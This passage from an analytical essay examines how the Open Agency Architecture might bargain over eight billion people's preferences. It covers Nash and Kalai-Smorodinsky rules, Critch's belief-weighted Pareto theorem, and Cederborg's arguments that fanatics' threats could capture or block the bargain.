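As in the grid example, the Nash rule gives the same answer whatever scale each person uses. This holds with the random-dictator baseline too, because the baseline rescales with each person's numbers. The solver therefore never has to compare Ruth's welfare with Colin's, which is very useful because nobody has found an accepted way to measure whether one person's wish is stronger than another's.

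But it also means that the rule can't apply the other test in Dalrymple's thirteenth problem, that the result be fair from a "depersonalized well-being perspective". In the grid example, Ruth and Colin both rated their best option at 100. Ruth's 100 included her husband's survival, while Colin's meant cheap power for his ovens. An observer concerned with well-being would give Ruth's points more weight. The Nash solution can't make that comparison between people, and Dalrymple doesn't say how it should be made.

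Payments can partly reveal how much an outcome matters to each person. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes two people dividing tokens that matter much more to one of them. The Nash solution gives them half each, although both would prefer that the person who values the tokens more take them all and pay the other. On this view, the mistake was leaving payments out of the options. A worldwide bargain could include them, but willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, so it would be a poor way to compare the well-being of a rich person and a poor one.

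### From three people to eight billion

Since the score is a sum of logarithms, it depends on percentage changes in people's gains. Halving a gain of 2 lowers the score by the same amount as halving a gain of 0.002. With few parties, this favours anyone who has little to gain, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that such a party has a stronger bargaining position. If every policy changes Amira's life only slightly, a percentage change in her small gain still counts as much as the same percentage change in either of the other two people's large gains.

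Among eight billion people, this advantage nearly vanishes. Halving one person's gain lowers the score by log 2, or about 0.69, which is offset if everyone else's gain grows by about nine billionths of one per cent. Even cutting someone's gain to a billionth of its former size is offset if everyone else's grows by about a quarter of a millionth of one per cent. A gain of zero can't be offset, because its logarithm is minus infinity. The rule therefore guarantees each person some gain above the baseline, but possibly a tiny one. The rescaling in Nash's proof gives the exact minimum, which is 1/n of the largest gain that person could have had with nobody else below their baseline. This fraction is a third for three people and one eight-billionth for the whole world.

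A person who can't gain at all would make the product zero for every policy. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) therefore leaves such people out of the bargain, and notes that a suitable lottery can make everyone who remains better off at once. The solver would still have to keep the excluded people from falling below their baselines, or they would lose the one protection the bargain offers.

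If a million people have identical utilities, however, their logarithms are also identical and add up, so together they count a million times as much as one person. Suppose that 99 per cent of people want a public budget to go to one cause, 1 per cent want it to go to another, and everyone cares only about the share their own cause gets. The random dictator gives the minority an expected 1 per cent of the budget. Any change from there helps one camp and hurts the other, so the bargain changes nothing. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) proves more generally that if everyone's ideal lies at one of two ends of a line, bargaining among all of them returns whatever baseline they started from.

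Giving 1 per cent of the money to 80 million people out of eight billion seems fair, but the Nash rule rates this as equal to giving them a 1 per cent chance of the whole budget and nothing otherwise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split money between causes would be just as happy with a lottery for all of it, and count this against the Nash approach. The objection is much more serious for a policy that might govern the world for decades, since the losing side would have no later lottery in which to recover.

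Forbidding lotteries would create a different problem. According to *Rational Bargaining* (2026), the Nash solution violates a condition of rational choice that matters only when the parties can't mix options freely.

Minorities can do better when there are several issues to trade. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two sides disagree about two questions, and each side cares mainly about a different one. Winning both is worth 10 to a side and −10 to its opponent. If each side wins the question it cares about most, both get 9. When the sides are equal in number, bargaining over one question at a time means a coin toss on each, with an expected value of 0 for everyone, whereas bargaining over both at once gives everyone 9. A solver that worked on one electricity grid or one clinical trial at a time would miss trades like this.

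If one side in this example has 99 per cent of the people, the random dictator will almost certainly come from that side. The majority's baseline is therefore 9.8, so the trade, worth 9 to each side, would be a loss for it. The minority's baseline is −9.8. The Nash solution then gives the trade a probability of only 1.2 per cent, and the majority wins both questions the rest of the time. The minority ends up at about −9.76, even though choosing the trade over a majority win on both questions would gain the minority 19 points and lose the majority only one.

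This result is largely due to the baseline. When gains are measured from the random-dictator draw, a group's size counts twice, once in the baseline and again in the sum of logarithms. If the solver instead measured gains from a world without superintelligence, and that world were worth −10 to everyone, the probability of the trade would be 20 per cent. Dalrymple already uses that world to limit the dictator, and he doesn't explain why the bargain should measure gains from the draw instead. The simpler baseline would often be better for small minorities.

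One person's turn as dictator has a weight of one in eight billion. If Ruth's choice would move Colin's utility by 100 points, it moves his baseline by about a hundred-millionth of a point. The draw also does little to protect Ruth. In *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin study how much a procedure can guarantee to a person whom everyone else opposes. If there are at least as many people as options, no procedure can improve on the guarantee from choosing an option at random. With ten policies, that would give Ruth a 10 per cent chance of her favourite, whereas a simple draw among dictators guarantees her only one chance in eight billion and might otherwise give her the worst policy. Dalrymple's restriction adds a floor that the simple draw lacks. Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin say that their approach is relevant to small committees and "emphatically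 not to political elections".

A false report can still have a large effect, because the bargain must keep every person above the baseline. Suppose the earlier example had eight billion people, each with a favourite policy worth 10 to that person and 1 to everyone else, while W is still worth 6 to all. The baseline falls to just over 1, and the bargain chooses W. If Ruth falsely reports that W is worth 0 to her, the solver has to give her favourite a probability of about 10 per cent to bring her back to her baseline. Her true expected utility rises to 6.4, and everybody else's falls from 6 to 5.5. If 91 people told the same lie, the probability of W would fall to about 9 per cent, and everyone, including the liars, would end up with roughly 1.5.

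### Adding up welfare or equalising shares

The main alternative to Nash's rule is to add up everyone's utilities and choose the policy with the largest total. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes this as the most commonly accepted method in the social sciences, philosophy and AI development. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports it. If a group's choices between lotteries meet the usual consistency conditions for a single person, and the group never goes against a unanimous preference, then the group must be maximising some weighted sum of its members' utilities. Nash's rule breaks one of these conditions because it can rank a coin toss between two policies above either policy alone.

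Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and with the wrong ones, choosing the policy with the highest total can be very unfair. If Ruth triples her numbers, X is worth 30 to her and W is worth 18. The total for X is now 32, against 30 for W, so X wins and leaves Colin and Amira with 1 each. The Nash rule still selects W. Putting everyone on a standard scale first would stop Ruth from gaining this way, but *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues against doing so because it can leave some parties worse off than if they had made no agreement. If Ruth's life really would go three times as well, though, there is a good case for using the total, and the Nash rule can't take that difference into account.

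This may be why even supporters of bargaining judge the results by totals. *Bargaining Over Bias* simulates 20 stakeholders negotiating fairness settings for an AI system. Its proposed protocol starts from the median and then applies Nash bargaining, but the paper scores the outcome by the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of the sum for choosing between moral theories. The case for the Nash rule is stronger in a bargain among people, because people, unlike theories, can refuse a deal that leaves them worse off.

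Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed another rule for two parties. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could have without pushing the other below the baseline. Like Nash's rule, it needs no common scale. In the example with W, extending it to three people gives the same answer, because the three positions are symmetric.

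The Nash solution can leave a person worse off when new options are added. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) describes a case in which the solution gives two people 0.7 each. After new options appear, it gives one of them 0.8 and the other 0.65, although every old option is still available. In the OAA, an AI search would keep adding policies to the list, so a person might benefit from asking for the search to stop early. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's condition about deleting options with one that prevents such losses.

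With more than two people, however, giving everyone the same fraction of their best gain can be wasteful. Suppose one policy gives Ruth, Colin and Amira gains of 1, 0 and 1, and another gives them 0, 1 and 1. A coin toss between the two policies gives Ruth and Colin half of their best gain on average, and Amira all of hers. Making the fractions equal would mean taking away half of Amira's gain without helping Ruth or Colin.

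The rule also doesn't account for how many people want the same thing. The table applies all three rules to the public budget, assuming that everyone uses the same scale and that nobody gets anything if the talks fail.

| Rule | Share for a minority of 1 per cent | Share for one dissenter among eight billion | Needs a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Nash | 1 per cent | One eight-billionth | No |
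| Kalai and Smorodinsky | Half | Half | No |

Giving each side half the budget makes sense between two firms or two states, but in a bargain among everyone, one person could claim half the world's budget just by wanting something nobody else wants.

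## What happens when people disagree about facts as well as values?

Ruth, Colin and Amira have so far disagreed only about what they want. Real stakeholders will also disagree about what each policy would do, and Dalrymple meant to allow for that. His solution to the thirteenth problem in *A list of core AI safety problems* begins by accepting "differing models and specifications from all stakeholders". He had already written in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's account that the OAA would elicit "even differing world-models". He doesn't say what should happen to a stakeholder whose model turns out to be wrong.

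According to a 2017 theorem, if a bargain is Pareto-optimal by each party's own beliefs, the AI system must give more and more weight to the goals of the parties whose beliefs better predicted events.

### Bets inside a bargain

Harsanyi's argument for maximising a weighted sum of utilities, with fixed weights, assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) drops that assumption. It gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

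An even split gives them 20 each. But suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and gives it to Bob if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, and so does Bob. Both prefer the bet to the even split, although one of them will get nothing.

A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. With equal weights, it splits the cake whatever the colour. If one person has more than two thirds of the weight, that person always gets the whole cake. To carry out the bet, the robot has to favour Alice after seeing red and Bob after seeing green.

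Critch's theorem generalises this. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁, …, wₙ such that, whatever has happened so far, the policy chooses an action that maximises

Σⱼ wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far, given the actions so far) × Eⱼ(Uⱼ).

Here Eⱼ(Uⱼ) is the utility that person j expects from the action under their own model. Pⱼ is the probability that this model assigned to what the system has since observed, so a person's weight falls if their model made those events unlikely. If everyone has the same model, these probabilities are equal and the weights reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weights. Critch gave the proof for two parties, and Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that it works the same way for more than two.

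The proof has three steps. First, because the parties can use lotteries, the expected utilities they can reach form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum of those utilities. Second, this weighted sum equals the expected utility in an imaginary world where a single weighted draw decides whose model is true and whose goals count. Third, the best policy for that world treats each observation as evidence about the draw. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the draw picked Alice rises whenever her model predicted the observation better than Bob's did. The draw selects her goals together with her model, so her goals gain weight too.

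The theorem doesn't fix the starting weights, and even a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal. In Dalrymple's proposal, the Nash rule would set each person's starting weight to one divided by that person's expected gain. If the solver calculates each person's gain using that person's own probabilities, the result is Pareto-optimal by those probabilities, so the weights must then change as Critch describes.

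### Five hard winters

Suppose Ruth and Colin start with equal weight in a bargain over the power grid. Colin pays for professional forecasts and gives each coming winter a 0.9 chance of a severe power shortage. Ruth has read that new power lines have solved the problem, so she puts the chance at 0.1. Both treat the winters as independent. Severe shortages then occur in each of the next five winters.

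| Severe winters so far | Colin's weight to Ruth's | Ruth's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 1.2 per cent |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0.14 per cent |
| 5 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.0017 per cent |

If both rate outcomes from 0 to 100, then after three winters a single point for Colin outweighs everything Ruth could lose. Frequent shortages are also the greatest danger to her husband's ventilator, so she has the least influence when she needs it most.

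Ruth had no reason to refuse these terms at the start, because by her own probabilities she would hold an average of 82 per cent of the weight after the first winter. Colin expected the same for himself. The theorem assumes that they knew each other's forecasts and that neither wished to revise their own any further.

The shift can also give a small minority almost all the weight. Suppose 1 per cent of eight billion people share Colin's forecast, the other 7.92 billion share Ruth's, and everyone starts with equal weight. The minority would have 45 per cent of the total weight after two severe winters and 99.8 per cent after five.

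This is hard to reconcile with a promise to represent everybody. Good forecasts cost money and often require education, and a person can be wrong about power lines while knowing what a blackout would do to their family. The bargain would still literally meet the promise, since everyone expected to gain when they agreed to it. People who lost their weight in the bargain would also keep whatever protection the safety specification gave them, and benefit wherever the better forecasters wanted the same things.

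Much of Ruth's loss comes from her certainty. If she had given Colin's forecast even a 10 per cent chance of being right, the ratio after five winters would be just under 10 to 1, and no number of severe winters could push it past 10 to 1. An elicitor could therefore protect people considerably by asking them how they might be wrong.

The opposite extreme is a person who rules something out entirely. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such a case in a simulation in which an agent moves between squares on a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of moves slip. When the researchers made every move succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight successes, which multiplied the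 first party's relative weight by about six, it turned towards goal 1. When they made the ice slippery, the agent slipped on its first move. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover.

The researchers then estimated how each losing party would see its prospects as the agent moved. On the slippery lake, the first party would have known after one move that the agent would never reach that party's goal. Desai and colleagues warn that such parties may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell say that the method helps negotiations only if the parties still honour the contract after the bets have been settled. In practice, the rule would be harder for individuals to escape than for states, because a government that lost its weight might be able to withdraw its computers or its money, but Ruth could not.

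The solver would also need people to report their beliefs honestly. In the reviews of this work that NIPS published in 2018, one reviewer suggested that the method removes the reason to cheat, because people benefit from supplying a model that predicts well. Critch, however, lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, and the cake example shows why. Suppose the solver uses the Nash rule with the random-dictator baseline, which gives each person an expected utility of 15. If both are honest, it chooses the bet. If Bob pretends to think that red and green are equally likely, he seems to gain less from the bet, so the solver compensates him. He still gets the whole cake if it looks green, but if it looks red, there is now a two in three chance that they split it. Judged by each person's real beliefs, Bob's expected utility rises from 27 to about 28.3, and Alice's falls from 27 to 21.

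### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Critch's theorem assumes that a policy everyone prefers is better. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin disputed this in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), arguing that a shared preference has no moral force when people hold it for conflicting reasons, which he called spurious unanimity. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

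Mongin's objection holds even if everyone is rational. Alice and Bob may both have good grounds for their forecasts, but they can't both be right. If p is the probability of red, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. It beats an even split for Alice only if p is above two thirds, and for Bob only if p is below one third, so no value of p makes it better for both. If their points are comparable, the bet also lowers their total from 40 to 30, whichever colour appears. So it would pass the first test in Dalrymple's thirteenth problem, that people gain by their own judgment, but fail the second, which is about well-being judged impersonally.

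One can still argue for allowing such bets. Forbidding them means overruling people's judgement about their own interests, and someone would have to decide whose factual beliefs to use instead. Critch and Russell also wanted to make agreement easier, because two countries that can't agree on a policy for a shared AI system may build separate systems and race each other. A deal is easier to sign if both sides expect to win the bet. This argument is strong for rival states but much weaker for eight billion individuals, almost none of whom could start a race if the talks failed.

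The OAA would at least have the information to detect spurious unanimity. Mongin says any defensible version of the Pareto principle must consider people's reasons as well as their preferences. Elicitors would record both, so a solver could check whether any single set of probabilities would make a policy better for everyone, a check the cake bet would fail.

### A shared model, ranges and short terms

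The most direct way to keep the weights fixed is to make everyone use one world model. This was davidad's plan in December 2022. ARIA's 2024 call for proposals seems closer to that plan than to the 2023 one, because the bargaining solutions ARIA asked for didn't cover disagreements about facts.

With a shared model, Harsanyi's theorem applies and nobody's preferences count for less because they predicted badly. But people who reject the model may no longer expect to gain from the bargain. If the shared model gave red and green equal chances, the robot would split the cake, and Alice and Bob would each feel that they had given up 7 points. This conflict is unavoidable in general. Mongin discusses an impossibility theorem which implies that merging people's probabilities and utilities separately can't always respect their unanimous preferences, unless the method simply adopts one person's views.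 He would reply that some unanimous preferences don't deserve respect. That seems right for the cake, but it would be harder to accept if people disagreed about whether the AI system itself was dangerous.

A second remedy is to replace single probabilities with ranges. The OAA texts adopt this in some form, since the safety guarantee has to hold for every model in a set. If Alice and Bob both assumed only that the chance of red is between 0.1 and 0.9, the bet would be worth 3 to each of them in the worst case, and both would prefer the split. Dalrymple also wanted to leave human decisions especially uncertain, which would discourage bets on how people will behave.

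Ranges work less well if the set has to include every stakeholder's model. One person who expected any AI controller to fail could then stop every controller from passing. If reviewers may exclude that person's model, they are again deciding whose beliefs count. Dalrymple doesn't say in the texts which of these he intended. He might have meant a shared set for the safety proof and personal models for the bargain, but then the weights in the bargain would still shift.

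Critch's theorem doesn't cover ranges of probabilities, as the NIPS reviewer who discussed cheating also pointed out. If Ruth had said that the chance of a severe winter was anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability she gave to five in a row could be as low as 1 in 100,000 or as high as 59 per cent. Colin's weight relative to hers could then be anywhere between 1:1 and 59,049:1. Existing theorems about combining preferences based on ranges are discouraging. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even when everyone has the same set of probabilities, a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting people's tastes. It attributes impossibility results of this kind to spurious unanimity.

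The third remedy is to run the policy for a short term and then bargain again. The OAA texts all include a time limit, but the limits range from a week to decades. If Ruth and Colin returned to equal weights after every winter, her share would never fall below 10 per cent. Under a single agreement lasting twenty severe winters, the ratio of his weight to hers would pass ten quintillion to one. With short terms, however, nobody can bet on anything that will become clear only after the term ends. Judged by the parties' original beliefs, a series of short bargains is therefore usually worse than one long one, but this drawback seems worth accepting in a scheme meant to represent everybody.

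A new bargain restores Ruth's weight, but she may enter it in a worse position. If the first policy leaves her poorer or removes the batteries that protected her husband, her fallback will be worse and the Nash rule will give her less. In a reply under his list, Dalrymple explained that a policy's score excludes anything that happens after its timer runs out, so harm to Ruth's future bargaining position would count only if it mattered to her before then or broke the specification. Colin would also have a reason to delay the new round. None of these theorems covers renewed bargains, and Critch and Russell left for future work the case in which the parties keep some control over the system once it is running.

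## Could a few hostile people capture or block the bargain?

Under Dalrymple's original rule, a group that wants other people hurt could gain far more than its share of influence, and in some cases all of it. His later restriction on the dictator removes most of that danger, but it also allows two sufficiently stubborn people to block the bargain.

### Leverage from a threat

Thomas Cederborg, a researcher who studies which goals a powerful AI should have, raised this problem in April 2024 in the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*. Some people sincerely believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and a powerful AI would be very good at torture. If a failed bargain leads to a random draw that might make such a believer dictator, everyone else will concede a lot to avoid the draw.

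Suppose Gregg takes Amira's place in the bargain with Ruth and Colin. Gregg is one of Cederborg's names for a person committed to punishing heretics. He rates the four earlier policies as Amira did, but his favourite is a fifth, H, in which the AI torments Ruth and Colin.

| Option | Ruth | Colin | Gregg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 10 |
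| W | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| H | −1,000 | −1,000 | 20 |

Ruth and Colin now each have a baseline of (10 + 1 − 1,000)/3, or about −330. Gregg's is (1 + 1 + 20)/3, or about 7.3. W would leave Gregg 1.3 points below his baseline, so the solver can't choose it. Z gives gains of about 330.7, 330.7 and 2.7, and no lottery beats their product of about 292,000. The solver therefore moves from W to Z. Ruth and Colin fall from 6 points to 1, and Gregg rises from 6 to 10, although nobody carries out H.

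Most of this loss comes from the threat. If H were a harmless pleasure, worth 20 to Gregg and 1 to each of the others, the solver would choose W about 80 per cent of the time and H otherwise. Ruth and Colin would expect about 5 points each.

The result can also be worse than having no AI at all. Suppose there is a lesser punishment, L, worth −50 to Ruth and Colin and 18 to Gregg. The baselines don't change, because L is nobody's favourite, but L's product is about 834,000, so the solver chooses it. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) had already described this kind of deal. The fanatics give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one, and their victims agree because they have no other way to remove the threat.

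Gregg has a third of the draw here, which makes his position unusually strong. Suppose instead that fanatics like him make up 1 per cent of eight billion people. Everyone else would choose W, which is still worth 6 to each of them. The fanatics now consider W worthless, but still rate H at 20 and L at 18. The outcome depends on how bad H is for its victims.

| Value of H to each victim | Chance that the solver chooses L |
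|---|---|
| −1,000 | 1.3 per cent |
| −10,000 | 2.9 per cent |
| −100,000 | 19 per cent |
| −1,000,000 | 100 per cent |

In the last row, the victims' baseline is about −10,000, so moving from W to L reduces their gain by only about 0.5 per cent. Because the Nash rule depends on percentage changes in gain, it treats the victims, in Cederborg's terms, as almost indifferent between the lesser punishment and what they actually want.

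One fanatic among eight billion would need a far worse threat. For the solver to choose L with certainty, H would have to be worth about −3.6 × 10²¹ to each victim. Cederborg expects a clever enough AI to find horrors as bad as required. His example of a *lesser* punishment is to create 10¹⁵ minds that the victim cares about and torment them for 10¹⁵ years. Some readers replied that a person's utility has a limit, so further horrors eventually make no difference. If so, a lone fanatic can't capture the bargain, but 1 per cent of the population still might. The elicitors would have to find that limit by asking people how small a chance of unimaginable torture they would accept, and many would probably say they wouldn't accept any.

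### A parliament of everyone

Bargaining from a random draw began as a way for one person to deal with moral uncertainty. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. Someone unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible that person finds it. The delegates trade votes and propose compromises. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote.

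The lottery gives delegates for the larger theories a reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira, who is choosing dinner and gives 40 per cent credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters. Under ordinary voting, that theory's delegates could win with the most votes and ignore the 20 per cent of delegates who think that eating pork is always wrong. Under the lottery, they have only a 40 per cent chance of winning, so they have reason to look for a meal that both sides can accept.

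In his page on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky applied the parliament to people. Each person would have a delegate who represented what that person would want after learning and thinking more. The delegates would negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, although none would take place. He hoped this would let a small group that cared strongly about animals protect them from a majority with only a weak wish to harm them.

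But it gives the same leverage to a small group that cares strongly about harming others. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) argues that the method failed when it moved from theories to people. Kira would be surprised if one of her moral theories called for torturing another, but among billions of people, some certainly want others to suffer.

Yudkowsky had accepted the criticism in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* by August 2023, when Dalrymple proposed the same random-dictator baseline. A note on the page gives an example in which 1 per cent of people would create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. For everybody else, the random draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore accept a deal that gave them nothing, and the 1 per cent could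 "steal the entire future". Yudkowsky calls this more than enough reason to reject the baseline. According to the note, anyone who might miss the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to carry out CEV.

That is the most the 1 per cent could demand, and the Nash rule might give them much less. Suppose everyone values a share of the future in proportion to its size. If the 1 per cent would value owning the whole future as highly as creating Hell, the Nash rule gives them 2 per cent of the future. If they would value owning it only a fiftieth as highly, they get about half, and if only a hundredth as highly, they get almost all of it. Their share grows as they care less about anything except hurting people, which is a very bad property for a bargaining rule.

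### Two people who block everything

Dalrymple answered Cederborg with the rule that the dictator must leave nobody worse off than they would be with no superintelligence. In the example, this excludes H and L. Gregg's best permitted choice is Z, so everyone's baseline returns to 4 and the solver chooses W again. The worst Gregg can now threaten is to leave the others no better off than they would be without the system.

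This answers the worry about capture well, as long as life without superintelligence would be tolerable. Cederborg points out that if that life would be terrible for everyone, a policy could treat some people very badly and still count as an improvement for them. The restriction also requires much more agreement than before, because every available policy must now be acceptable to each of the eight billion people by their own standards.

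Cederborg answered that no policy could pass this test. He added a second man, Jeff, who is as committed as Gregg to punishing heretics but belongs to an incompatible religion. Each considers any improvement in a heretic's life a change for the worse, and no reward could persuade him to accept it. Between them they count everyone as a heretic, including each other. Any policy that improves someone's life therefore makes Gregg or Jeff worse off by his own standards, and any policy that punishes someone makes that person worse off, so the dictator has no policy to choose from.

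The solver would then have to leave the world as it was. Dalrymple used the phrase "a flop rather than a foom" ("foom" is slang for a runaway AI) to describe a different failure, in which the safety proof is too weak to justify releasing a policy. An empty menu would also be a flop, but the OAA was supposed to protect people from whoever builds a dangerous AI first, and two fanatics could deny everybody that protection.

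In later exchanges, Cederborg argued that even one fanatic is enough to block the bargain. In his example, Bob thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish a particular sinner, and he would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. The sinner would rather have no AI than be punished. Any AI that decides the fate of the world must either punish the sinner or not, so one of them will object to it.

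A reader who came to accept this argument suggested changing the baseline so that the AI already exists but does nothing. Bob could then no longer complain that a proposal would create an unethical AI. Cederborg replied by describing another person, who doesn't think an inactive AI is in charge of anything and objects only once it acts. This person seems stranger than Bob, but a rule that requires unanimity has to work for everyone, however unusual their views.

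People could also pretend to be like Bob. If Ruth reported that every policy except X was worse than no system, X would be the only policy left, and she would get 10 points instead of 6. If Colin also reported this about every policy except Y, no policy would be left. The solver couldn't distinguish these bluffs from sincere reports.

### Dividing cake

The reader who suggested the new comparison had at first doubted that hostility would rule out every deal. In one example, nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake, and a machine can make twenty more. They all want cake, but the fanatic resents each cake a heretic receives as much as he enjoys one of his own. If each heretic gets one more cake and the fanatic gets eleven, each heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. The division is unfair, but everyone is better off. The reader noted that real fanatics and heretics already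 trade with each other.

The argument works whenever a fanatic demands only a finite number of extra cakes, h, for each one that goes to somebody else. He then needs more than h/(1 + h) of all the new cakes. At the reader's rate, h = 1, that is more than half regardless of population, so one such person among eight billion could claim over half of humanity's gains.

With a second fanatic, the deal can collapse. If each resents everyone else's cake at the reader's rate, including the other fanatic's, each needs more than half the total, which is impossible. In general, k fanatics of this kind need more than kh/(1 + h) of the cakes between them, so a deal that benefits everyone exists only if

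h(k − 1) < 1.

If one person in a thousand were hostile in this way, k would be eight million, and each hostile person would have to enjoy one cake more than they resented eight million cakes given to other people. Because this condition depends on proportions, making more cake would help only if resentment levelled off as other people became richer, while the fanatics kept enjoying more cake for themselves.

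If the fanatics share a religion and resent only what outsiders receive, everyone can still gain. But with 1,000 fanatics at the reader's rate, the rest of humanity would have to share less than a thousandth of the cake.

Few people resent everybody else. The same reader later cited survey results in which over 20 per cent of respondents said they would take a punch to make sure that someone they disliked received two. That suggests they would accept at least half a unit of harm to themselves for each unit done to the other person, and three people who felt that way about everyone would be enough to prevent a deal. But this is easy to say in a survey, and most people who say it probably have a particular enemy in mind.

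The cake argument therefore shows that ordinary spite need not ruin a bargain in a small group, but it doesn't save one that needs the consent of eight billion people. If only one person in a billion were as uncompromising as Gregg, and such people occurred independently, the chance of there being at least two would be 99.7 per cent. To block the bargain, they would also have to want incompatible things, for example because they disagree about who is a heretic, but that would not be unusual for two fanatics. Dalrymple's standard in *A list of core AI safety problems*, "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements, seems achievable only if the solver may sometimes overrule a person's objection.

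### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own remedy is to give each person influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. The AI would count somebody's preference about Ruth only if it showed concern for her well-being or if she approved of counting it. Gregg's wish to see her tormented meets neither condition. With such wishes excluded, H has no special appeal for him, and he can't veto a policy because it makes Ruth's life better.

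This rule deals with capture and most blocking, and it treats everyone alike. It also restricts what a group can ask for. Cederborg gives the example of Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else wants Dave to become someone who doesn't like it. The AI could change him without side effects, and nobody in the example values autonomy for its own sake. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, while one that gives him a say would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can give every individual this kind of influence and still be described as doing what a group wants.

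In a scheme that promises direct representation, this means ignoring almost eight billion people's preferences on one question because Dave disagrees. That seems right for knuckles, but most policies affect many people at once. Colin's preference for thin reserves could kill Ruth's husband, even though it isn't about him. The exception for concern could also let harmful preferences through, since many persecutors have believed they were saving their victims' souls. Cederborg presents this kind of influence as necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and accepts that many cases will be unclear.

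The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that if just two people each have the final say over one personal matter, the outcome can be one that everybody likes less than some alternative. A solver that ignored people's preferences about one another could therefore also be inefficient, passing over a deal that all of them wanted.

### Leaving out hostile preferences

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, argued in 1977 that a utilitarian should entirely disregard preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, because utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others and so can't require anyone to help one person hurt another. On this view, a hostile person still belongs to the moral community, and their other wishes still count. The solver would ignore Gregg's desire for H but still count his desire for cake.

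This principle is appealing, and economists seem to apply it without saying so. Cederborg remarks that an economist who calls a tax reform good for everyone doesn't worry about people who want heretics to burn. Leaving this assumption unstated does no harm in an ordinary political debate, but somebody would have to write it down for the bargaining solver, and the wording would determine whose wishes count.

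Such an exclusion would be hard to word. A woman who wants her attacker imprisoned wishes for something that will make him suffer. Her motive might be revenge, justice or the safety of others, and she may not know which. If the solver excluded every wish to see someone punished, it would ignore views about justice that most people hold. If it excluded only wishes with bad motives, the elicitors would have to judge people's characters, and Gregg would say his motive was justice too.

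Removing hostility also wouldn't prevent every block. Cederborg describes two men who care about ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once used the stones of an old temple to make a newer one, which later fell down. One man thinks that any AI able to rebuild the older temple has a duty to do so, and the other thinks the same about the newer one. Neither wishes anyone harm, and hardly anyone else would mind which temple the AI rebuilt. But if each man would rather have no AI than one that neglected its duty, they leave the menu empty, as Gregg and Jeff did. To avoid this, the solver would have to ignore or limit sincere and peaceful convictions as well as cruel ones.

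### Boundaries before bargaining

A simpler defence could use the safety criteria for plans in the ninth problem on Dalrymple's list, which include "not violating the natural boundaries of humans". If the specification applied these criteria before the bargain began, the solver would never consider H. Nobody would have to examine Gregg's motives, and his preferences would count like anyone else's in choosing among the remaining policies.

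Boundaries protect everyone equally, including people whom no elicitor has interviewed. They also give a more reliable floor than comparison with a world without superintelligence, because they still hold if that world would be terrible. But somebody has to draw them first, and that also involves moral choices. People disagree about whether a government may vaccinate a child against the parents' wishes or force-feed a prisoner on hunger strike. If whoever writes the specification settles these questions, they are no longer open to bargaining.

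Cederborg doubts that boundaries could protect a person from an AI that wanted to hurt them. Such an AI could leave Ruth's body alone and instead create and torment minds that she would care about. He compares patching such gaps one by one to keeping a superintelligence in a box by fixing only the holes that humans can find. The objection is strongest against an AI that has already adopted Gregg's goals, and weaker in the OAA, where the system searches for limited plans and a separate checker tests them. That checker can still enforce only the boundaries that somebody thought to write down.

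Boundaries also don't stop anyone from blocking the bargain. They stop Gregg from hurting Ruth, but if the bargain still needs his consent, he can prevent her from gaining anything.

### Doing without unanimity

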